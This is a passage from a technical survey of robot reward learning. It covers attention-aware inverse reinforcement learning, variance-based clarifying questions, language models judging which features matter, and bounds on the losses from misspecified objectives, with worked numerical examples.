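Here τ is a movement, φᵢ(τ) is the value of feature i for that movement, θᵢ is the feature's weight in the person's reward function, and βᵢ, which is never negative, is the person's attention to the feature. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

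Suppose the robot can make only two movements, one 10 centimetres from the laptop (φ = 1) and one 40 centimetres away (φ = 4), which are otherwise identical. A person then chooses the far movement with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3βθ)). The table applies this formula to three people. The last column gives the probability that each would produce one particular series of ten demonstrations, five near and five far.

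| Person | θ | β | Chance of choosing the far movement | Probability of the ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to the laptop, attentive | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.00098 |
| Cares about the laptop, distracted | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.00098 |
| Cares about the laptop, attentive | 1 | 1 | 95% | 0.00000019 |

A standard learner is built on the assumption that the demonstrator pays equal attention to every feature, so it leaves out the distracted person. It assigns the indifferent person about 5,000 times the probability of the other attentive person. But the distracted person fits the recordings exactly as well as the indifferent one, and a thousand more demonstrations from someone in the same state of mind would not change that.

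Partial attention causes the same trouble, because the learner can infer only the product of β and θ from the demonstrations. Someone with a weight of 1 and a fifth of full attention behaves exactly like a fully attentive person with a weight of 0.2. The robot uses θ alone to plan its own movements, so a learner that assumes full attention will give the laptop a fifth of the correct weight.

To tell the two people apart, somebody has to change β while θ stays the same. If the distracted person starts attending to the laptop, they choose the far movement 95% of the time, while the indifferent person still chooses it half the time. Three far movements in a row would then favour caring over indifference by about 7 to 1.

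### Assumptions from outside the recordings

The problem is more general than attention. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all their biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. They also argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because for every sensible account of a person there is another of similar complexity in which the person wants exactly the opposite and plans against their own wishes. A learner therefore needs assumptions that it cannot get from watching people.

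The attention model makes at least two assumptions. The first is that β is never negative. If it could be, a person with θ = −1 and β = −1, who wants coffee near the laptop but acts against their own wishes, would be indistinguishable from the attentive person who cares. The second is that people attend to a feature when a robot asks them to.

If researchers already know the reward, they can infer what the demonstrator paid attention to. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated 1,000 drivers on a grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice, and set the penalty for hitting each obstacle themselves. A driver biased towards ignoring ice would cross a patch and risk sliding into a parked car. From 125 trips per driver, the software estimated how strongly each driver tended to ignore each kind of object.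 Its estimates were good for cones but worse for parked cars, because overlooking a parked car risked such a large penalty that even drivers biased against noticing them mostly took them into account. In the coffee example, the learner knows neither the reward nor what the demonstrator paid attention to.

Unintended variation can also look like a preference. In a simulation from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a person pushes a robot's arm down so that it carries coffee closer to the table, and accidentally pulls the cup towards their own body. A robot that updated its estimates for all the features at once learned that the distance to the person mattered, and the person had to undo this later. They corrected this robot during 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 when it updated only the feature that had changed most. Updating only that feature assumes that the largest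 change is the one the person meant.

### From the spread to a question

Merker and colleagues propose using variance to decide what to ask about. In their main example, a robot arm carries a coffee cup, and four features matter: distance from the laptop, distance from a person, height above the table, and how upright the cup is.

A variance means little on its own, since distance may naturally vary more than tilt. The software therefore needs a reference for how much each feature varies when people attend to it and when they don't. Four features give 16 possible sets of attended features. For each set, the researchers simulated a demonstrator who pursued those features and ignored the others, and recorded 20 demonstrations. They then drew samples of ten demonstrations 500 times and calculated each feature's variance in each sample. This gave two reference distributions for each feature,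 one for when it was attended to and one for when it was ignored.

The software compares the real demonstrations with these distributions and looks for the set of neglected features that best explains all the variances. Suppose the observed variance in laptop distance is six times as likely under neglect as under attention, and each of the other three variances is four times as likely under attention as under neglect. If every set is equally plausible beforehand, "only the laptop" is six times as likely as "nothing neglected" and four times as likely as "the laptop and the table". The calculation treats the features as independent, although Merker and colleagues acknowledge that they are often correlated. On a small table, for instance, moving away from the laptop may mean moving towards the person.

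The variance test does not separate neglect from indifference, because a feature that a busy person overlooked and one that nobody cares about both vary widely. To avoid asking about the fork and the apple, the researchers first give the list of features to a language model, GPT-5.2, and keep only those it labels relevant to the task. This also keeps the calculation manageable, because every extra feature doubles the number of sets to compare. But the language model makes part of the decision between neglect and indifference before the robot asks the user.

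The robot then tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle a feature, such as distance to the laptop, and asks them to demonstrate again with a focus on that feature. When it interprets the old demonstrations, it sets β low on the neglected feature and high on the others. For the new ones, it does the reverse.

This reweighting can make a large difference. Suppose the ten original movements split evenly between near and far, and after the question the person makes five more, four far and one near. If the learner pools all fifteen and assumes full attention, 60% of the movements are far, and it gives laptop distance a weight of 0.14. If it sets β to 0 for the laptop in the original movements, only the five new ones count, and the weight is 0.46. The published method uses low and high values of β tuned in simulation, rather than exactly 0 and 1. If the person were indifferent to laptop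 distance, the new movements would probably split about evenly again, and the weight would stay near zero.

The reverse setting keeps the learner from misreading variation in the other features. A demonstrator who is now concentrating on the laptop may let the cup tilt, and the learner should not conclude that the demonstrator no longer cares about spills.

The question is not entirely neutral, because asking someone to focus on the laptop implies that it matters. A person who doesn't mind how close the cup comes to the laptop has to show this by varying the distance while concentrating on it. Merker and colleagues suggest an extension in which the robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

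### One simulated teacher and twelve real ones

In simulation, a demonstrator gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the four features, then up to five more in response to the robot's questions. The researchers took the 20 movements that the learned reward ranked highest and scored them by the true reward. When the demonstrator neglected one feature, asking about the features that the variance test picked out worked better than asking about random ones, whichever feature was neglected. When the demonstrator neglected two, asking about the picked features still helped, but how much depended on the pair. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the score was already high before any questions, because a demonstrator who attended to the other three features could happen to do well on height too.

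These conditions favoured the method. The simulated teacher attended to each feature fully or not at all, as did the simulated demonstrators behind the reference distributions. When asked a question, it attended only to the named features. In a version with an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker added to the table, the researchers set the teacher's true weight on those objects to zero, so a language model could not be wrong to discard them.

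In the user study, twelve people guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. Each taught it under three conditions, in which the robot asked for demonstrations with no guidance, showed its own attempt first, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Each condition had two tasks, one where the robot's earlier training data had neglected distance to a person and one where the data had neglected distance to the laptop. The reward score in the table runs from 0 to 1 across the range of movements tested.

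| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward score | Workload score | Participants who preferred it | Tasks in which people said they emphasised the neglected feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 | 20 of 24 |
| Showed its own attempt | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 | 15 of 24 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 | 23 of 24 |

Naming the feature was the only condition that improved the reward. The improvement was about 2% of the range, and the reward differed significantly from that in the other two conditions (p < .001), but workload and preference did not. With no guidance, people usually emphasised the neglected feature along with others, and nobody emphasised it alone. After watching the robot's own attempt, people missed the feature in 9 of 24 tasks, according to the counts in *Robots That Know What to Ask*.

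But the table compares reweighted demonstrations in the last row with unweighted ones in the other two. Without reweighting, the demonstrations that people gave after the robot named a feature changed the score by −0.017, so they were no better than the rest. With reweighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant, so the benefit seems to come mostly from the weights. Merker and colleagues reply that only the named-feature condition justifies those weights, because it is the only one in which the learner has information about what it asked the person to attend to. That is a fair defence, and it suggests the question helps the learner interpret the demonstrations more than it helps people give better ones.

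When the robot asked about distance to a person, the spread between participants in laptop distance was 3.4 times as large as with no guidance, as one would expect if they were less careful about the laptop. But participants understood the question about the laptop in two opposite ways. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others kept the mug as far away as they could. On average, participants kept almost the same distance from the laptop as with no guidance (0.380 against 0.378 on the study's scale).

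The people who showed a safe working distance may have expressed a sensible preference that the learner could not represent. Its reward function multiplies the distance by a weight, so the reward can rise or fall with distance but cannot peak at about 20 centimetres.

The researchers told everybody to care about all four features, so the study also left out the case that makes the original ambiguity hard, in which a person is indifferent to one of them. The earlier demonstrations were a fixed set, so people were not correcting their own lapses, and the robot always named the right feature. The study tested whether people who care about a feature can show it when the robot asks.

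### Choosing between two movements

*Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up by the same researchers, drops the extra demonstrations because someone who had trouble keeping the cup away from the laptop may have just as much trouble the second time. Instead, the robot shows two movements and asks the person which they prefer.

Asking people to choose between options instead of demonstrating does not remove the ambiguity. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that comparisons alone generally cannot separate reward, attention and default tendencies. Two options may be close in value, or the person may not have noticed the difference. The paper also finds more circular preferences (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) in Chatbot Arena votes than chance would explain. No reward function that gives each option a single score can produce such a circle. Response times and eye movements contained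 information about the size of the difference between options that the choices lacked.

The follow-up addresses this by using what the robot already knows about each feature. The variance test and the language model together sort the features into three groups, and the learner starts with a different belief about each:

- For features that the demonstrator attended to, it keeps the estimate from the demonstrations.
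- For relevant features that the demonstrator neglected, it discards the estimate and treats all values of the weight as equally plausible.
- For features that the language model calls irrelevant, it assumes a weight close to zero.

The robot then shows the person the pair of movements for which their answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. Since nearly all the uncertainty is about the neglected features, these pairs tend to differ in those features. The robot can also name the neglected features and ask the person to focus on them. It then sets β to zero for everything else, and so treats the answer as evidence about the named features alone.

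The researchers simulated two scenes, the coffee table and a robot carrying a sharp utensil near a stove, with every choice of one or two neglected features, for a total of 20 combinations. They compared the three-part belief with the standard method, which also picks informative questions but starts from the flawed demonstrations. On average, the three-part belief gave a reward score 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. A version that only pushed the irrelevant features towards zero did better than the standard method but worse than the full version, so a good part of the gain came from discarding misleading estimates about the neglected features.

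The researchers also ran the learned rewards on a real robot arm carrying a knife in a kitchen, where the neglected feature was distance to a cat. Even after ten questions, the arm carried the knife substantially closer to the cat with the standard method than with the new one.

Naming the feature had mixed results in simulation. With one neglected feature, the score rose over the first few questions and then fell. The learner limits the overall size of the weights, so as the weight on the laptop grew, the weights on the other features had to shrink, and answers about the laptop alone gave no information about how to balance them.

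Twelve new participants then answered ten questions per task about the coffee scene, with and without the three-part belief and with and without an explanation naming the neglected feature. The belief and the explanation each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. People found the questions easier with the explanation, and their workload scores fell from about 25 to about 17, but they did not clearly prefer having it. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features.

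The explanation may have worked better with real people because the simulated person had no limits on attention. Without an explanation, the simulated person weighed every feature correctly, so telling them to look at just one could only remove information. A real person watching two robot arms move slightly differently may not know what to look for.

Choosing was also physically easier than demonstrating. Physical demand averaged 3.8, compared with 31.7 for the people who had guided the arm in the earlier study. Total workload was also lower, but the difference was not significant.

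### When the filter drops a feature that matters

In both papers, the language model decides which features are relevant before the user has any say. It is prompted to judge whether a typical human would expect ignoring a feature to commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and to answer no if this is unclear. A bowl on the table should therefore be judged irrelevant. If the bowl is an heirloom, its owner would want hot coffee kept away from it, but a model that always answered correctly would still exclude the bowl, because the question is about a typical human.

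In the earlier method, a dropped feature leaves the list of things the robot can ask about. The follow-up's three-part belief has further consequences, which one can work out from its equations. The researchers put the question about each feature to the language model ten times. If most of the answers are "irrelevant", the learner assumes a bell curve centred on zero for the feature's weight, with precision (one over the variance)

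λ = c × τ

where c is the share of "irrelevant" votes and τ is the typical precision for the features that the demonstrator attended to. Suppose τ is 100 and the owner's true weight on distance from the bowl is 0.5. With nine votes out of ten, λ is 90 and the true weight lies 4.7 standard deviations from zero. With six votes, λ is 60 and it still lies 3.9 standard deviations away. With four votes the feature counts as relevant, and if its distance varied widely in the demonstrations, the learner would probably treat every weight as equally plausible. A change of two votes in ten can therefore move the learner from complete openness to near certainty that the bowl doesn't matter.

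Because of that near certainty, the robot expects to learn little from a question about the bowl and prefers pairs of movements that differ in other ways. If it happens to show, without explanation, a pair in which one movement passes closer to the bowl, the owner's choice can still move the estimate away from zero, though the prior belief limits the shift.

Explaining the question can remove even this source of information. Suppose the robot says it is uncertain about distance to the person and shows two movements. Movement A keeps the coffee one unit further from the person than movement B does, while B keeps it three units further from the bowl. The owner gives each distance a weight of 0.5. If they follow the instruction and consider only the distance to the person, they choose A 62% of the time, and their answer gives no information about the bowl. If they still take the bowl into account,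 B is better by 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1, and they choose it 73% of the time.

The learner has set β to zero for the bowl, so it can only explain the choice of B by inferring that the owner wants the coffee closer to the person. B has a 38% chance under a weight of 0.5 on distance from the person and a 62% chance under a weight of −0.5, so the choice shifts the odds towards −0.5 by a factor of about 1.6. The robot has begun to learn that it should carry hot coffee nearer to people.

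The opposite mistake is easier to recover from. When the software wrongly classed a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, the robot discarded a good estimate and so started with a lower score, but the answers to its questions gradually replaced what it had lost. The researchers also acknowledge a limitation, which is that errors in the earlier sorting of features carry over into the learner's beliefs. They leave it to future work to revise the groups as answers come in.

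In the user study, the researchers supplied the correct three groups in every condition, so participants never saw a pair of movements chosen by a robot that had wrongly dismissed a feature they cared about. The study therefore could not show the harm from dropping such a feature.

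## Language models as judges of relevance in robot reward learning

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a language model decided which features the robot could ask a person about. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model more directly, to decide what the learned reward should ignore. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour.

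A robot arm hands over a mug of coffee in a scene with a table, a laptop and a person. Suppose the user guides the arm around the laptop a few times. The path may also happen to stay close to the person or high above the table, and with so few examples, a learner could take any of these features as the point of the demonstration. The user's instruction, "Stay away from the laptop", should make clear which one matters.

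The robot represents each moment with 19 numbers. Three give the gripper's position, nine its rotation, three the person's position, three the laptop's position and one the table's height. GPT-4o takes the instruction and a description of these numbers and produces a mask that marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For the laptop instruction, a correct mask has 1s for the positions of the gripper and the laptop and 0s for everything else.

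The reward model is a neural network that scores a state, given an instruction. Its training loss is the usual one for fitting demonstrations plus λ times a masking loss, which is the average over demonstrations of

Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) | r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ) |

Here s is a state in the demonstration, ℓ is the instruction, r is the score and mⱼ is the mark for component j. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is a copy of s with a random number between 0 and 1 added to component j. The factor (1 − mⱼ) is zero for relevant components, so only irrelevant ones add to the penalty. If shifting the person's position changes the score from 2.0 to 1.7, the penalty is 0.3.

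This is deliberate variation, like recolouring a cup and copying the speed. Nobody has acted in the altered scene, and in some cases nobody could, because changing one of the nine rotation numbers usually gives a set that matches no real orientation. The new element is a language model that chooses which features to vary for each instruction. The laptop's position varies under "Keep the cup upright" but stays fixed under "Stay away from the laptop". With a fixed list like the image designers', the choice could not change with the instruction.

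The designers still influence the choice. They wrote the list of 19 numbers, and their prompt to GPT-4o includes advice, such as to consider only horizontal distance for bulky objects like a person. If GPT-4o follows this advice, its mask marks the person's height as irrelevant before any user gives input.

### Deleting a component or penalising it

A simpler way to use the mask is to set every irrelevant component to zero, so that the reward model never receives its value. Hwang and colleagues call this hard mask explicit masking. Their own method uses a soft mask, because the network still receives the component and is only penalized for responding to it.

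The difference shows when the mask is wrong. Take a reward that is a weight w times a single component, and a user who chooses between two movements that differ by one unit in that component. If the user picks the higher one nine times in ten, the best-fitting w is 2.20. Now suppose the language model marks the component irrelevant. A hard mask removes it, and the learner predicts a fifty-fifty choice however consistently the user behaves. Under the soft penalty, the random number averages 0.5, so the price is λ × 0.5 × w. With λ at 0.2, the best w is 1.39 and the learner predicts the higher movement 80% of the time. With λ at 0.8 or above, the best w is zero and the soft mask does the same damage as the hard one. (Hwang and colleagues set λ to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot, but those values apply to a neural network and whole movements, so they are not comparable with the ones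 here.)

In simulation, Hwang and colleagues compared both kinds of mask with a model that takes the instruction as input but has no mask. They tested each learned reward on pairs of movements among newly arranged objects and counted how often it gave the better movement a higher score. With perfect masks, taken from the true preference, both kinds of masking beat the unmasked model. With GPT-4o's masks, hard masking did poorly, especially with more demonstrations, because extra demonstrations cannot restore a deleted component. Soft masking still matched or beat the unmasked model, which needed up to 4.7 times as much data to perform comparably.

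Two experts then guided a real arm through 1,200 movements, following 50 preferences they were given. The test measured regret, the gap in true reward between the best available movement and the one ranked highest by the learned reward. Compared with the unmasked model, soft masking cut regret by 59.4% with perfect masks and by 44.8% with GPT-4o's, so mistakes in GPT-4o's masks removed about a quarter of the improvement.

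Soft masking also gave the steadiest scores when the researchers added noise to the irrelevant components, but this is weaker evidence because the penalty trains for that steadiness.

### Two kinds of wrong mark

Like the people in the glass mug pilot, GPT-4o can mark too many or too few components as relevant. If it marks too many, the reward model may need more demonstrations. If it marks too few, training pushes the reward model to ignore something the user wants.

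Precision and recall measure these errors separately. Precision is the share of components marked relevant that actually are relevant. Recall is the share of relevant components that the mask keeps, so one minus recall is the share it wrongly drops, which is the more harmful error.

Hwang and colleagues measured both for six simple preferences, such as staying close to the laptop or away from it, with the same pair for the table and the person. Some instructions were clear, while others, such as "Stay away" or just "Table", were ambiguous. To clarify an ambiguous instruction, GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the arm had made a detour around the laptop, "Stay away" could become "Stay away from the laptop", and GPT-4o would make its mask from the clarified instruction. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published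 precision and recall.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | Relevant components lost, per 100 relevant | Irrelevant components kept, per 100 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0 | 27 |
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 9 | 80 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 12 | 37 |

Clarification more than halved the number of irrelevant components kept, which is the milder mistake. The paper describes it as improving all the measures, but recall fell by 0.028, about one standard error of the difference, so the fall may be due to chance. There is no sign that clarification reduced the harmful mistake, dropping relevant components. The combined score, F1, still rose from 0.670 to 0.783 because it weights precision and recall equally.

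The pattern makes sense because "stay away" gives a language model little basis for excluding any object, so it keeps several. With a clarified instruction it keeps only one or two, and if GPT-5 has picked the wrong object, the right one is among the components to ignore. GPT-5's suggestions included the correct instruction 76.4% of the time, averaged over five rounds. The researchers used the most accurate round to train the reward models, but a robot in a home could not identify that round without already knowing the correct instruction.

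Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that wrong masks can make the reward model less robust, particularly when instructions are ambiguous or nuanced. They suggest letting people correct the masks, or having the method track how uncertain each mark is.

### What the instruction leaves out

The perfect recall for clear instructions is also less reassuring than it looks, because each preference in that test involved only one feature, which the clear instruction named. People seldom name everything they want. Someone who says "Stay away from the laptop" probably also assumes that the coffee will stay in the cup. A language model that reads those words accurately will mark all nine rotation numbers irrelevant, and the masking loss then trains the reward model to ignore tilt, even if every demonstration kept the cup upright.

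Earlier work with hard masks had the same difficulty. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), a user described a task, such as picking up something to drink water out of. GPT-4 then answered yes or no to whether each type of object and colour in the simulator was relevant. The software kept the pixels of the relevant objects and blanked out the rest, and the robot learned its policy from what remained.

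Across 13 tasks, this took fewer demonstrations than ordinary copying. Eighteen people took significantly longer to list the relevant features by hand than to check a list that GPT-4 had already filled in. Robots trained on GPT-4's lists did about as well as robots trained on the lists people had checked. However, three of the researchers had defined the correct features for every task, and nearly everyone would agree on the answers for most of the tasks, such as which letters are vowels. The study shows that GPT-4 can supply common knowledge quickly, but it does not test a case like the glass mug, where two users mean different things by the same words.

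*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from the same year, addresses preferences that the user doesn't state. For example, a user asks a robot to throw away a can and demonstrates a path around a drill on the floor. The instruction doesn't mention the drill, so the first method deletes it and the robot cannot learn the detour.

To check the mask against the demonstrations, the software searches for two demonstrations in which the masked scenes are identical but the movements differ. The person may have responded to something the mask removed. GPT-4 receives both unmasked scenes, proposes hidden preferences such as "avoid electronics", and gives each a probability. If the probabilities are spread out enough that their entropy exceeds 1.0, the robot asks the user. Three equally likely preferences have an entropy of 1.10 (using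 natural logarithms), so the robot would ask. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.64, so it would use the most likely one.

This check catches the harmful kind of mistake only if someone has demonstrated the task both with and without the drill in the way, which altered copies of one recording can't provide. GPT-4 must also flag its uncertainty about why the user avoids the drill. If the user avoids it because it belongs to a neighbour, GPT-4 may confidently attribute this to the drill being electronic, and the robot will then steer around laptops without querying the user.

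In nine simulated scenarios with widely shared preferences, the method tended to do better than the earlier one, but the difference was significant in only four. Twelve people then took part in a study of more personal preferences, such as a favourite food. They heard a background story, such as guests coming to dinner, and described what they wanted in their own words. Robots that used these descriptions did better than robots that relied on GPT-4's best guess.

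That study is unusual because it measures the robots against each participant's own list of relevant features. Peng and colleagues call this reasonable because earlier studies had shown that people can select the features that suit their own preferences. But these participants made their lists by editing GPT-4's suggestions, so some of what counts as their preference may have come from the language model.

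### Preferences built from five features

Hwang and colleagues simulated users whose preferences depended only on five features the researchers had chosen: distance from the table, from the laptop, from the person and from the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. Each feature could count positively, negatively or not at all, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the case where no feature counts.

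In these experiments, nothing outside the designers' list could matter. No simulated user kept coffee away from an heirloom bowl or carried the blue cups slowly, and the 19 numbers include neither a bowl nor a colour. The experiments therefore test whether a language model can match an instruction to the right items on a short list. The results show that this ability saves data, but they cannot show how often people care about something the designers left off.

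Evidence from chatbots suggests that this could happen often. Chen and colleagues found that people's ratings were at least as strongly associated with features left out of their survey, such as length and refusal language, as with measures of the attributes it covered.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, lets the list of features grow. A user watches the robot and types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" GPT-4o can then add a feature and write the code that measures it, broaden the feature from laptops to all electronics, and mask features that no longer seem relevant. On seven simulated navigation tests, where 1 is the best possible score, this method scored between 0.91 and 1.00, while a method that started from a long list of features and could only mask them scored between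 0.43 and 1.00.

The masking step still requires a guess about whether features the person didn't mention matter. In the paper's example, GPT-4o removes a wooden bowl from the robot's features after the remark about the laptop. That is right for most people, but someone who complains about the laptop may also care about the bowl and not think to mention it until after a coffee spill.

Twelve people corrected the robot in a user study, again towards preferences the researchers had set. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense handles widely held preferences but "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones".

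### Checking the judgement against people

In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), 24 participants looked at images and said how they wanted a robot to behave. Two language models turned these statements into rules, and the participants rated how relevant the rules were. Both models produced relevant rules, with no significant difference between them. Because the participants were rating rules they had been shown, they could spot an irrelevant rule more easily than a missing one, so the ratings are better evidence of precision than of recall. The participants also never saw a robot act on the rules.

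Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, directly compared human and language-model judgements of relevance, though for chatbots. They paired new requests with facts that a language model had extracted from users' past conversations, such as that a user is a Java developer. Three human annotators and five language models, including GPT-5.4, decided whether each fact should affect the answer. Over 3,969 pairs, the language models marked 20–40% more facts relevant than the people did.

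Including too much in a robot's mask is a milder mistake than including too little. It is more worrying that the language models agreed strongly with one another while disagreeing with people. *Asking Smarter Questions* asks a language model ten times and uses the vote count to set how firmly the robot dismisses a feature. If several different models can share a misjudgement, ten answers from one model are weak evidence that it is right.

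However, the annotators in this comparison were judging facts about strangers, who might have disagreed with them too. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) used the judgments of the users themselves, who were trying out an assistant that writes personalised research reports. Four language models received the same background as each user, including papers and highlighted passages, and six worked examples. They then predicted whether the user would like or dislike a given part of the output. None did better than a rule that always gives the more common answer. These models had far more information about each person than GPT-4o gets from "Stay away from the laptop", although liking a report is not the same as caring about a bowl.

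## What a wrong choice costs a value learner, and how to limit it

Designers, language models and users sometimes treat a feature as incidental when it matters. The harm depends on what the system then does. A classifier that ignores colour makes a mistake when somebody shows it a bird whose colour matters. A value learner searches for whatever its reward function scores highest, so it may sacrifice an ignored feature whenever doing so raises the score.

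Suppose a robot can carry coffee across a table by a hundred routes, five of which pass over an heirloom bowl, and its reward function doesn't account for the bowl. If it picked a route at random, it would pass over the bowl 5% of the time. If it always chooses the shortest route and that route is one of the five, it passes over the bowl every time.

A wrong choice does more harm when the system searches through more options. Suppose a chatbot writes several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. The reward model ignores a certain warning, and one answer in twenty leaves it out, uses the space for something the model rewards, and so outscores every answer that includes it. If the chatbot writes only one answer, the user misses the warning 5% of the time. This rises to 56% with 16 answers and 96% with 64. A classifier faces this kind of selection only when people search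 for its mistakes, as spammers do with a filter.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes pessimism as a remedy when a chatbot picks the best of several answers. Its theoretical model assumes that the true reward depends only on certain features and that the learned reward errs only in the others. These assumptions fit a reward model that gives credit for something worthless. They rule out the opposite mistake, which a reward model makes when it ignores the warning.

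### How much a hidden feature can cost

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give a measure of the danger in hiding features from a learner. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w\* whose squares add up to 1. The learner sees the features only through a matrix A, which in the simplest case keeps some features and drops the rest. The teaching risk is

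ρ(A; w\*) = max ⟨w\*, v⟩ over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Here v is a change in the features that the learner cannot see, ‖v‖ is its length, and ⟨w\*, v⟩ is the resulting change in true reward. The teaching risk is therefore the most that an invisible change of length 1 can add to the true reward.

Suppose the first feature is distance from a laptop, with a weight of 0.8, and the second is distance from the bowl, with a weight of 0.6. If the learner cannot see the second feature, the only changes it misses are in distance from the bowl. One unit of that distance is worth 0.6, so the teaching risk is 0.6. If the laptop's distance were hidden instead, the risk would be 0.8, and if neither were hidden, it would be 0.

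When A simply drops features, the risk is the square root of the sum of their squared weights. Dropping 36 features with a weight of 0.1 each also gives a risk of 0.6. A designer can therefore create as much risk by discarding many minor features as by discarding one major feature.

The bound on lost performance applies to a learner that imitates its teacher. Let μ(π) be the list of feature totals that a policy π collects on average, with later moments counting for less. If the learner's policy π_L matches the teacher's policy π_T perfectly in everything the learner can see, then their true rewards R satisfy

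|R(π_T) − R(π_L)| ≤ ρ × ‖μ(π_T) − μ(π_L)‖

Suppose the teacher's totals are 10 for the laptop and 10 for the bowl, and the learner's are 10 and 5. The teacher earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 14, and the learner earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 11. The loss is 0.6 × 5 = 3, the most the bound allows.

A learner will rarely match the teacher perfectly. If the mismatch in what it sees, ‖A(μ(π_T) − μ(π_L))‖, is less than ε, the theorem gives

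|R(π_T) − R(π_L)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ × D

where D is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. The number σ(A) is the smallest length that A gives to any vector of length 1 at right angles to all the invisible changes, which is 1 in this example. With ε at 0.1 and D at 10, the learner loses less than 6.1. More demonstrations can reduce the 0.1 but not the 6.

The guarantee is loose. Haug and colleagues trained learners with randomly chosen views of a grid world with a hundred features. As the teaching risk fell, the learners' performance varied less, but many did well even when the risk was fairly high. A learner also can't calculate its own teaching risk, because the formula uses the true weights, which the learner is trying to infer.

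A teacher who does know the weights can limit the loss by choosing demonstrations carefully. In one example, five squares in a row have rewards rising from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right, and the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle square. If the teacher heads for the right end, the learner may end up at the left end, because the two ends look the same to it. A less ambitious demonstration, moving back and forth between the middle square and the one to its right, is safer because the worst imitation only moves between the middle square and the one to its left.

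The teacher can also reveal hidden features one at a time, starting with the one that reduces the risk most. In simulation, this worked consistently better than revealing features at random. But the teacher has to know which features the learner is missing.

### When the system keeps optimising

A learner that imitates its teacher stays near the teacher's behaviour on the features it sees. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a system that instead maximises its objective as far as it can. In the paper's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always wants more of each. The system's objective includes only J of them (J < L), and limited resources force trade-offs.

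They prove in their first theorem that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could give up a little more of it to gain a little of an attribute that the objective includes.

The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimisation eventually takes the person's utility below any chosen level, whichever attributes the objective includes. First, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the person must be compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

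In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Limited attention and space keep the sum of the squares of these four values at or below 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective because these are easier to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below zero. Utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, all four attributes reach 5 and utility rises to 20, the best possible. The system then keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each, the others are zero, and utility has fallen to 14.1. The system's own objective rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so anyone watching only that number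 would see steady improvement.

The theorem does not establish how quickly the harm occurs, and a robot carrying coffee has much less to trade away than a system that fills millions of screens. It also assumes that people always want more of every attribute, which is untrue of someone who wants the mug about 20 centimetres from the laptop. The worry behind it is still current, since *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also starts from a true reward too complex to write down exactly and an agent that optimises an approximation.

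Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. A weight of zero, by contrast, lets the robot sacrifice an unmentioned attribute to improve the others. But keeping these attributes fixed requires the robot to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed.

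The second remedy is for the person to keep revising the objective so that it includes the attributes they care about most at the time. In the recommendation example, the designers would have to step in when utility reached 20. The guarantee holds only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot can waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best guaranteed result.

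### The case for letting designers decide

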